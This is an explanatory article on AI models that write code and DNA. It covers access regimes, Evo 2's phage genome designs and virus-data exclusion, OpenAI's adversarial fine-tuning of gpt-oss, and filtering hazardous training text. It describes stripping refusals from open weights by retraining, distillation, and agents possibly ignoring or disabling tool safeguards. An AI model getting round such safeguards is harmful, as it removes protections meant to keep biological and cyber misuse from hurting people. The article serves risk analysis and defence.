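# AI models that write code and genomes, and how access to them shapes biological and cyber risk

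## What these models do and who can use them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The best-known ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, work with human language and write software. Others work with DNA, the molecule that carries the hereditary instructions of living things. The language models can now also discuss genetic sequences and operate the specialised programs that biologists use to design new ones.

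Software and DNA design are both dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can help or harm. A model that finds security flaws helps network owners repair them and helps intruders get in. A model that predicts how a virus will evolve helps vaccine makers, but could also help someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Much of the argument about risk is therefore about who may use a model, with which safeguards, and whether anyone can withdraw it after release. Access so far has ranged from free download to withdrawal at a government's demand.

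### Predicting the next item

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software compares a great many of these predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. To write new text, a program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

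Computer code is also text, so the same procedure produces software. In the programming language Python, "range" very often follows "for i in", and an open bracket needs a closing one. With enough examples, a model also learns longer patterns, such as how a function at the top of a file constrains the later lines that use it.

Developers then improve the result by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data to change what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a method that rewards a model for answers whose correctness a computer can check. Code suits this method because a computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests.

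DNA is also a sequence, a chain of four chemical units called nucleotides, written as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell usually uses as the recipe for a protein, and a genome is an organism's complete DNA. A genome language model is trained on DNA sequences and can score them and generate new ones. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a genome model trained mostly to predict the next nucleotide, at a scale comparable to mid-sized language models. They found that it could pick up an abstract pattern from a few examples in its input, an ability that researchers had often attributed to special features of human language. This supports the view that large-scale prediction itself produces the ability, whatever kind of sequence the model is trained on.

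The same calculation lets a model both generate sequences and score them. For a sequence of items x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the score is the model's estimate of P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each term is the probability of an item given everything before it. A researcher can change one letter in a gene and compare the new score with the original. Evolution has mostly removed changes that break something vital, so a sharp drop in the score suggests a harmful mutation.

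*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) lists the main uses as predicting the effects of such variants, finding the stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and generating new sequences. Some genome models, such as the early model DNABERT, learned instead by filling in letters that their developers had hidden. Researchers adapt DNABERT to prediction tasks.

Despite the similarities between code and DNA, a computer can't test a new DNA sequence by running it, as it can a program. A high score from a model means only that the sequence resembles those that evolution has preserved.

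### Genome models, general models and agents

AI can come to work on a DNA sequence in three ways that are easy to confuse. All three exist today.

The narrowest system is a genome model working alone. It is one kind of biological AI tool, a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. It takes in DNA letters and outputs either scores or further DNA letters. The user needs enough computing skill to run it and enough biology to interpret the output. Such a model also cannot refuse a request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that the usual method for making chatbots safe, training them to decline harmful requests, presupposes a request that expresses some intent. A string of nucleotides expresses none, so developers of genome models have to rely on other measures, such as data exclusion, which means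 leaving hazardous data out of training so that the model performs badly on it.

A general model can also reason about a sequence given to it as text. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a test on a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained them for this task, yet the strongest beat specialised protein models by reasoning alone. The sequences tested came from unpublished work at another company, Dyno Therapeutics, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. However, Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting one trait is far easier than writing a genome that works.

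The remaining arrangement is an agent, a general model set up to carry out many steps itself, such as writing and running code. An agent can write a short program that sends a sequence to a specialised tool, read the result, correct its mistakes and try again, so it need not work out the biology from the letters itself. Anthropic gave one of its models a set of protein-design tools and no human help, and says that the model matched or beat skilled human operators. The model produced strong candidates for drug design for nine of the 14 target proteins, and the company was still investigating those candidates when it published. RAND, a research institute, has tested seven general agents on choosing and operating biological tools.

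An agent may also build the specialised tool itself. In another project, an agent assembled data on cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a small model that matches cells with the same function in distantly related animals. Anthropic says the work took more than a week and was largely autonomous.

These differences affect where safeguards can go. A general model can refuse a request, and its provider can inspect the conversation. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, argues for monitoring agents separately because evidence of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code and data access, with no single exchange that looks alarming. It also argues against relying on protections inside the biological tools, since an agent may ignore or disable them.

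### Who can use a model, and on what terms

Most of what a developer can do after releasing a model depends on who holds its weights, which are stored in one or more files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. Four points in that range matter most for biological and cyber risk.

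| Terms of release | What the provider can see | What the provider can change or withdraw | What a user can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nothing, once someone runs a private copy | Future versions and its own download page, but no existing copy | The model itself, including its safeguards |
| Hosted, with safety classifiers | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps records | The model, the safeguards and any user's access | Instructions and connected tools; sometimes limited fine-tuning through the provider |
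| Trusted access | The same, plus the user's identity and stated purpose | The same, including one organisation's permission | The same as for a hosted model, with fewer requests blocked |
| Withheld | Its own internal use, and that of any chosen partners | Everything | Nothing, for the public |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters have been released, so anyone can run and change it. "Open source" normally also implies the training code and a permissive licence. Releasing the weights is irreversible. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can share it. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove the effect of the training that made it decline harmful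 requests.

Chan and colleagues regard the choice of access as more consequential than any other safeguard because monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer controlling where the model runs. Excluding data from training still limits a model after others have downloaded it, but further training can restore part of what the developer left out, so exclusion slows misuse more than it prevents it.

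There are still good reasons to release weights. Training a leading general model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open release lets people who can't afford that study and adapt one. Users can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there, and outside researchers can look for faults the developer missed. But not everyone who can download a model can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates availability, meaning what a developer has released, from accessibility, meaning what people can use in practice. Someone with the weights of a large model still needs the computing power to run it and the skill to set it up, though coding agents have reduced the skill needed.

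Most biological AI tools are at the open end of the access spectrum. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which counted 1,107 tools and examined 57 leading ones in detail. The analysts classed 23% of the leading tools, or about 13, as potentially dangerous. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is only about eight tools. The analysts also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers were not holding back the riskier tools. A separate survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

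A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can run a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent most biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic also required all traffic on models of that class to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It could later change these rules without releasing the model again. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) promised changes to data retention.

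Providers have imperfect control over the models they host. Classifiers block some harmless work and miss some harmful requests. Users can also train another model on a hosted model's answers, a process known as distillation. This can transfer some of the hosted model's abilities to a model the provider doesn't control. Providers also try to detect distillation.

Under trusted access, a provider gives fuller use of a model to people or organisations whose identity and purpose it, or someone acting for it, has checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit security organisation NTI, proposes tiers that match the checks to the risk of each tool, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user. NTI adds that a provider that knows its users can also oversee what they do. As of November 2026, Anthropic offers the same underlying model to everyone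 as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The weak point is the insider, who passes the checks honestly, or whose employer does, and then misuses the access.

A developer may also withhold a model from general release, but some people usually still use it. Staff may work with it every day, and selected partners may have it too, so withholding a model can overlap with giving trusted access to it. Outsiders usually know least about these models because few people outside the company can test them.

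The four positions differ most when someone wants to reverse a release. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes how a 2026 demand from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. The same demand about an open-weight model would not have stopped the copies people had already downloaded.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

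Concern about these models rests on two claims, which the Frontier Model Forum separates. The first is that AI lowers the expertise a person needs. Using many biological tools requires knowledge of both biology and computing, because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write small programs and interpret technical output. A general model can help at each stage, or an agent can do the work. This claim can hold even if AI only makes existing abilities available to more people, without advancing science.

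The other claim is that AI raises the worst harm an expert could do, because people who already have training, money and laboratories might use it to design something they could not have designed otherwise. This would matter even if only a few people gained access.

Both claims are about uplift, which is what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do with other available resources. A chatbot that explains a textbook method gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Writers do not always specify the alternative. Chan and colleagues, for example, define uplift only as doing complex research faster and with less expertise. The alternative affects the result, because a study that compares AI with no help will find more uplift than one that compares it with a search engine.

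Uplift is also hard to measure because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a realistic trial of weapons work could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers therefore tend to test harmless tasks that require similar skills. These tasks are better for testing the claim about novices than the claim about experts, since testing the highest possible harm would mean attempting something new and dangerous.

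Experts disagree about which group gains more. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Governments and groups with similar resources already have high capability, so they gain proportionally less, although a small gain could matter more in their hands. Which group gains more matters for decisions about access, because blocking hazardous requests from the general public mainly addresses unskilled users and does much less about a well-funded team that can retrain an open model.

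### Acting on a computer and acting in a laboratory

Cyber risk differs from biological risk in that the code a model writes can act immediately in a digital system. An agent can find a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it, run the code and check whether it worked, entirely on a computer. Failed attempts use few resources, and the agent can learn from each one to improve the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal and state-linked groups were already using general models in their operations when the report appeared in February 2026. Defenders can work at the same speed if they get the tools in time.

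To turn a biological design into something real, someone has to obtain materials, make the DNA, get it to function in a living system and test the result. Chan and colleagues treat the manufacture of DNA as the critical point between the digital and the physical. DNA synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check what customers order and who they are, applies at this step. The work after that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain at the bench and rarely write down, and designs often fail. Predicting a protein's shape, designing a protein, generating a genome, building an organism that lives and building one that causes serious disease are separate achievements, and success at one does not imply success at the next. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a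 laboratory had confirmed that it worked.

A dangerous level of ability is easier to recognise in cyber than in biology. A model that breaks into a test network gives evaluators direct evidence of what it can do. A high score on written biology questions does not show whether a person reading the answers could carry them out. SecureBio expects biological danger to emerge gradually, with no clear threshold, and warns that governments may not agree on what counts as dangerous when it arrives. It does not regard biology as the lesser risk. A pathogen can reproduce and spread after release, and the delay before release helps only if somebody uses it to intervene.

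The physical barrier is also higher for some groups than for others. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents now plan long projects and run software or robotic workflows well, but still struggle with hands-on work and ambiguous bench results. They therefore help a group with an automated laboratory far more than a person working alone, and the paper's near-term concern is well-funded groups of that sort. Chan and colleagues add that the barrier could fall as such laboratories mature, because robots would do more of the steps that now require trained people.

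## Evo 2, a genome model anyone can download

Evo 2 is a genome language model that anyone can download, run and change. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, California, developed it with the chip maker NVIDIA and scientists at Stanford University and the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses. They released it in February 2025 with a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and the journal *Nature* published the final version in March 2026. Because Arc can't see what people do with their own copies, the developers had to put the main safeguard in place before the release, by leaving viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data.

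### What Evo 2 predicts and generates

Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2's training data held over 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 whole genomes, as well as DNA sequenced in bulk from samples containing many organisms. The earlier Evo 1 was trained only on single-celled life. Evo 2's data also covered humans, other animals and plants, and was about 30 times as large. Training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The model can process up to a million nucleotides at once, eight times as many as Evo 1, so it can relate distant parts of a genome.

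Arc described Evo 2 as similar in scale to the most powerful language models, which is true of the amount of data but less so of other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Evo 2 at 40 billion parameters in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, closer to a medium-sized language model. It also estimates that the largest training runs in biology use about a hundredth of the computation of leading general models. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does. If so, a developer's choice of training data has a large effect on what the model can do.

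Most published uses of Evo 2 are predictions. In tests on BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, the model was more than 90% accurate in separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026) describes work by outside groups. One team applied the model to people with Alzheimer's disease and found that its scores for variants near the gene APOE reflected how much each variant might contribute to risk.

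Another team tested Evo 2 on genetic variants in farm animals, using a measure that gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Evo 2 scored 0.921 when the team compared variants regardless of type, and 0.844 when it compared only variants of the same type. The lower figure better reflects how well the model assesses individual mutations, because some types of mutation are more harmful than others and a model can score well just by telling the types apart.

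Evo 2 can also write DNA. The 2025 preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reported generating sequences as long as whole genomes, including those of simple bacteria. At first, the developers could evaluate these sequences only on a computer, by comparing their statistics with those of real genomes. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a commentary published in the months after the release, pointed out that nobody had built any of the genomes and tested them in living cells. It added that many of the computer tests resembled tests of recall. A model trained on a close relative of a genome could pass them without having learned how genomes work.

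In one laboratory test, the developers designed stretches of DNA that a mouse cell should keep open for reading in some places and packed away in others. As a demonstration, they made the pattern spell "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code. Collaborators at the University of Washington put the DNA into mouse stem cells, and the measured patterns closely matched the predicted ones, scoring 0.92 to 0.95 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Results were weaker on a harder task, in which only four of 24 designs meant to be more open in one type of human cell than in another showed more than a twofold difference.

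Along with the weights, Arc published the code for training and running Evo 2 and the training data, a collection called OpenGenome2. The code and data let others check how the developers trained the model and build on their methods. By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2 more than 88,000 times from the code-sharing site GitHub, its versions on Hugging Face more than 100,000 times, and the training data more than 48,000 times. These figures count downloads, and one laboratory may make many. The full model needs a lot of computing power, but people without the equipment can use Arc's website, Evo Designer.

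### Sixteen working viruses

The clearest test of whether a model can write a genome is to build the genome and see if it works. Brian Hie of Stanford and the Arc Institute led a team that did this with bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. They started from phiX174, a well-studied phage that infects *E. coli*. The team posted its results in September 2025, and *Science* published them on 6 August 2026.

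The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to generate thousands of candidate genomes and filtered them down to nearly 300, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). They built 285, and 16 of these (5.6%) produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some outcompeted natural phiX174, and a mixture of the working phages killed *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to phiX174. Arc Institute reports that the working phages had no effect on unrelated strains of bacteria.

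This was an advance in writing genomes. A model can produce a plausible gene without knowing much about the genes around it, but the parts of a genome have to work together. *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac, 2026) explains that a single mutation can stop a virus from functioning. The team had the model write each whole genome in one pass, and Hie says they added nothing to it. The model had therefore learned enough about how this kind of genome fits together to write at least 16 that worked.

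The study is much weaker evidence that AI can write genomes in general. PhiX174 has only 11 genes, and about 94% of the designs the team built did not work, even after software had removed the least promising candidates. Larger genomes appear to be much harder to write. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which longer sequences from Evo 2 failed to reproduce features of real genomes, such as their large-scale organisation and the arrangement of the DNA that controls genes. Larger genomes are also harder to test. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* notes that the developers regard laboratory testing as a major challenge, because making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive.

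Experts disagree about how new the viruses are. Chan and colleagues describe them as substantially novel, but Pappas (2026), in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, reports that they are more than 90% similar to existing phages. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, "eukaryote" (2026), a blogger with an academic background in phages, goes further and compares the work to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem, giving it the first line and then praising it as a poet.

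The two views are partly compatible. The designs are variations on a known virus, as the blogger says, so they are poor evidence that a model could invent a new kind of virus. But it is difficult to change several percent of a genome at once without breaking it, and the changes let the mixture kill bacteria that phiX174 could no longer kill. A design is therefore not safe just because it is close to a natural virus. Chan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from later work in which Evo 2's viable phages also stayed close to known ones.

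These results do not show that Evo 2 could design a virus that infects people. The phages infect only bacteria, and the models were trained on a great many phages but no viruses of humans or other animals. The team could also tolerate a high failure rate because it could test each phage on a dish of bacteria. The phage study did not test for several further properties that a virus would need to cause serious disease in people, including the ability to reproduce in human cells and to spread from person to person.

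Researchers also don't know how well success with phages predicts success elsewhere. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas it is unclear how training data translate into ability. A model might need examples of a particular virus to reproduce it, or it might work it out from a broader collection. If the second is true, leaving a list of dangerous viruses out of the training data would give less protection than it seems to. Berke also said nobody has a good sense of how quickly early signs of an ability to design viruses would develop into the full ability. Doni Bloomfield, who studies biosecurity law at Fordham University, thinks researchers should not extend the work to viruses that infect more complex life without safeguards.

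The hoped-for benefit is better treatment of drug-resistant infections, which kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. Doctors can sometimes treat these infections with phages. Bacteria can become resistant to a phage too, but Hie argues that a mixture of different phages would be harder to resist. The blogger doubts that the study has good implications for medicine. The experiments only partly support Hie's argument, because they took place in the laboratory and no patient has received the phages.

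### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Arc's developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from Evo 2's training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The developers kept the genomes of phages, which infect only bacteria. They used data exclusion because a genome model can't refuse a request, and a filter on a website would not help much once people had their own copies of the model.

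Arc gives safety as its reason. A model that wasn't trained on a family of viruses should be bad at judging whether a mutation would damage one of them and at writing a new one. Developers of language models have tried the same approach with text.

The developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Arc Institute reports three results:

- Evo 2 was worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses, so it had not picked up their patterns indirectly from other organisms.
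- It was also worse at related tasks, such as judging the effects of changes in those viruses.
- When testers tried to make it produce proteins from viruses that cause disease, the output was "effectively random".

Arc concludes that any phage designed with the model would be very unlikely to harm human cells.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the model's own developers, and other attempts to get something out of the model might succeed where theirs failed. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 much less helpful to researchers who study human viruses to make vaccines than to researchers who study bacteria, because the developers can't remove the harmful uses of this knowledge and leave the helpful ones.

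Researchers later found that fine-tuning could partly reverse the exclusion. The model regained some ability to predict, which Chan and colleagues describe as modest. Predicting is also far from designing a virus that works. *Science* published a commentary alongside the phage study by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University. In the passage that Kovac quotes, they call the exclusion "commendable" but leave open how easily and completely someone could undo it.

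The present risk from Evo 2 therefore looks low. As released, the model is close to useless for writing the proteins of dangerous viruses, and the published attempt to restore that ability had limited success. Anyone who wanted to make a human pathogen would also still have to do the laboratory work. This judgement covers only Evo 2 as it stands now, and Arc says that later, more capable models will need further work on safety.

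Besides exclusion, the phage researchers recommend that anyone designing whole genomes consult safety specialists throughout the project, according to Zhang (2026) in *AI首次从零生成功能性噬菌体*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. They also think that existing safety rules can cover this kind of work if regulators adapt them. Inglesby and Hanke go further, calling for laws that require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, whatever model the customer used.

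### How common open release is

Evo 2 is unusual for its size and for how much Arc published with it, but open release is normal in this field. The best evidence for this comes from two surveys, a detailed one of a few leading tools and a briefer one of many models.

The first is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, the analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe mentioned earlier. It covers 1,107 tools from 76 countries, and almost as many of them appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the ratings for the 57 tools that the researchers assessed in detail: 13 red (high concern), 15 amber (to be reviewed case by case) and 29 that needed no immediate action.

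Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source part, and eight of the 13 red tools were fully open. Riskier tools were no harder to get in this sample, but the sample was too small to rule out a weak tendency to restrict access to them.

The index also rates the potential for misuse, which is different from showing that a tool would help someone cause harm. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static, while new tools appear all the time. It is now building an observatory to assess tools as they come out. The public will see summaries, while only trusted government users will see the details. RAND also plans a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their tools before deciding how to release them.

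The second survey, by Epoch AI, covers 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. The group searched about 34,000 papers and used language models to pick out the relevant ones and record their details. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. That figure includes leading general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%.

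That is about 17 models out of nearly 1,200. About a third of the 17 were trained on filtered data, so Evo 2, whose data Arc filtered, belongs to a group of perhaps six. Only one or so of the 17 had checks on requests or outputs while running, which is the main protection for general models. Evo 2 is also one of the few specialised models whose developers assessed the risks and tested for dangerous abilities before release. Of all the models surveyed, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment.

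A safeguard might add little to many of the models that lack one, such as those that predict how a small molecule will attach to a protein. The Global Risk Index is more useful here because it first assesses which tools could do harm. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards, because its staff checked by hand every model that the software had marked as having one but relied on the software for most of the others. Such errors are unlikely to change the overall result. Epoch AI's earlier survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, though they were more common among the most capable.

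Epoch AI's figures also show that "open" can mean different things. About 58% of the models came with code for running them and 46% with training data, but only 23% with downloadable weights. Just 3.8% were available only through a programming interface. Most developers share something, but few share everything as Arc did. Universities produce most biological models, which may partly explain the sharing, since academic scientists usually publish their methods and data so that others can check them. Large companies, which dominate general AI, have more reason to keep control of their models.

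### The case for openness and the reply

Arc's developers said they released everything to speed up research, and there is evidence that it did. One outside team used Evo 2 to build a smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside the cell, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of about 500. The team could not have done this through a website that returned only Evo 2's outputs. Epoch AI found that about one in five of the models in its survey started from an existing model. Dave Burke, Arc's chief technology officer, compares Evo 2 to the core of an operating system, on which other people build applications. Few university laboratories could pay for months of training on 2,000 advanced chips, so many of these projects would not have happened without a free model.

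Openness also helps people find faults. According to a March 2026 editor's note in Stanford University's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* (2025), feedback from users around the world helped the developers refine the model. Outside researchers have shown where its longer sequences go wrong, and others have tested how robust the exclusion is. If Arc had kept the model on its own servers, the public would know less about both. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science told Pappas that policymakers fear that too much regulation would slow useful research.

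The main reply is that nobody can undo an open release, as Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. Arc published Evo 2's weights in February 2025, before anyone had built a genome that the model had written. The first working phages became public seven months later, and the evidence that fine-tuning could weaken the exclusion also came after the release. These results were not alarming, but Arc could not have known exactly what it was releasing, and it could not have taken the model back if they had been worse. Developers of stronger models will be in the same position, since some of a model's abilities become known only after other people have worked with it.

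Supporters of openness can answer that one developer's caution achieves little if others release something similar. The Global Risk Index found tools from 76 countries, and if Epoch AI is right that data matter more than computing power, a determined group may not need the largest budgets. This argument is strongest for tools that many people could build and weaker for the most advanced models, which took months to train on expensive hardware and which few groups could copy quickly. Delaying the release of those models might give others time to prepare.

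A developer can also choose an option between full release and secrecy, such as the managed access that NTI recommends. Much of what scientists do with Evo 2, such as scoring mutations in a human gene, needs only the model's output, which a hosted service could provide. Building a smaller model from it or examining its inner workings requires much closer access. Under managed access, researchers would have to apply for that closer access, and the developer would have to pay someone to check the applications. This extra work and expense is hard to justify for a model with as little apparent risk as Evo 2, but would be easier to justify for one that could design viruses that infect humans or animals.

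## General models released with open weights

Unlike Evo 2, a general model can refuse a request, and it may lose this extra safeguard when its developer publishes the weights. Chinese companies now release the most capable open general models, and the best of these perform about as well as the best closed models did several months earlier.

### What the developer gives up

Late in training, developers teach general models to decline harmful requests. This changes a model's responses more than its knowledge, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals with further training. By 2025, many "uncensored" versions of open models were available online. As with Evo 2, the developer can neither update downloaded copies nor see how people use them.

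This loss of control also has benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users pay only for computing, and that no provider can change or withdraw the model they have built a product on. Some safety research, including the institute's own, also requires the weights. It is hard to keep the benefits of open release while avoiding the risks, because running a model privately protects a hospital's records but also hides an intruder's activity.

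### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of open models had usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker would change the model first. Before the release, their team at OpenAI adapted versions of the larger model for biological and cyber harm and tested them, but the company did not release these versions. The team assumed an attacker with technical skill and a budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

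OpenAI tested whether adapted versions of gpt-oss would reach "High", a danger threshold in its safety rules. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the adapted versions with o3, a closed model it had already placed below the threshold. The adapted model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In cyber, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

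To see whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download, OpenAI also compared it with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The adapted gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology. But on most tests, at least one of the other models already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would increase the biological abilities of open models at most slightly, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

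SecureBio, an outside group, worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. The adapted model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. The match with o3 made these results a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own. The evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang gave feedback, but OpenAI alone made the decision. OpenAI had also begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution, so its best closed systems were already near the threshold.

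A test like this can show that a skilled, well-funded team tried hard to make a model dangerous and did not get far with the methods available at the time, but it can't rule out that others will do better. Wallace and colleagues say that they may not have reached the model's full capability, that the scores were noisy, and that most of the tasks were harmless substitutes for the real ones. The finding that gpt-oss added little beyond other open models is more solid, because the team did not adapt those models and so probably underestimated them.

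The verdict also goes out of date, even though the weights stay the same. Better tools and training methods can get more out of an old model, and other models improve. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, o3 about 147, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, about 152. The margins of error are wide, but "below o3" no longer describes the best open models well. The gpt-oss release matters less now that people can download a stronger model. It is also a weaker precedent, because a similar test of a 2026 model could easily come out differently.

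A series of open models, each slightly better than the last, can reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as how much a release adds. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

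### Leaving hazardous text out of training

OpenAI tried to limit the biology gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous biosecurity text out of its training data and roughly halving several collections of biology material. The halving had no clear effect. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way.

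More thorough removal has worked better, at least in small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text that software had filtered to remove documents related to hazardous biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subjects but matched the others on unrelated questions.

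The team then trained the models further on the kind of text they had removed, to see how much training would restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the initial training. Those methods tend to hide knowledge that is still in the model, so a little more training can uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time. This may also explain why halving the data had so little effect on gpt-oss, since a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents.

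O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, expecting it to strengthen the protection. It gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often made the models better at the test questions.

The result has several limits:

- The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small, and were weaker than other open models of that size.
- The tests used multiple-choice questions on harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.
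- Ten times the resistance of a weak safeguard is still not a great deal, and someone who can afford a little further training can usually afford more.
- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in front of it, or that it finds with a search tool. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination that the team tried withstood every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues partly answer the last two points. They think high-quality hazardous text may be harder to get than computing power, because even a harmless research collection of similar text cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions. They also argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model may add little. This second answer is weaker for beginners, who might need a model to explain what they had found.

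Data exclusion therefore looks useful for open models in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and comes from a small share of text. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses for the same reason, though further training partly reversed the effect. Exclusion is probably harder to apply to cyber risk, because the skills needed to attack a program overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair one. A developer can't remove them without making the model worse at coding.

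### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding which earlier closed model an open model matches and counting the months between the two releases. The main figures for 2026 come from UK AISI, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose reports include *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

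| Published | Evaluator | Open models | Abilities tested | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading models since January | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
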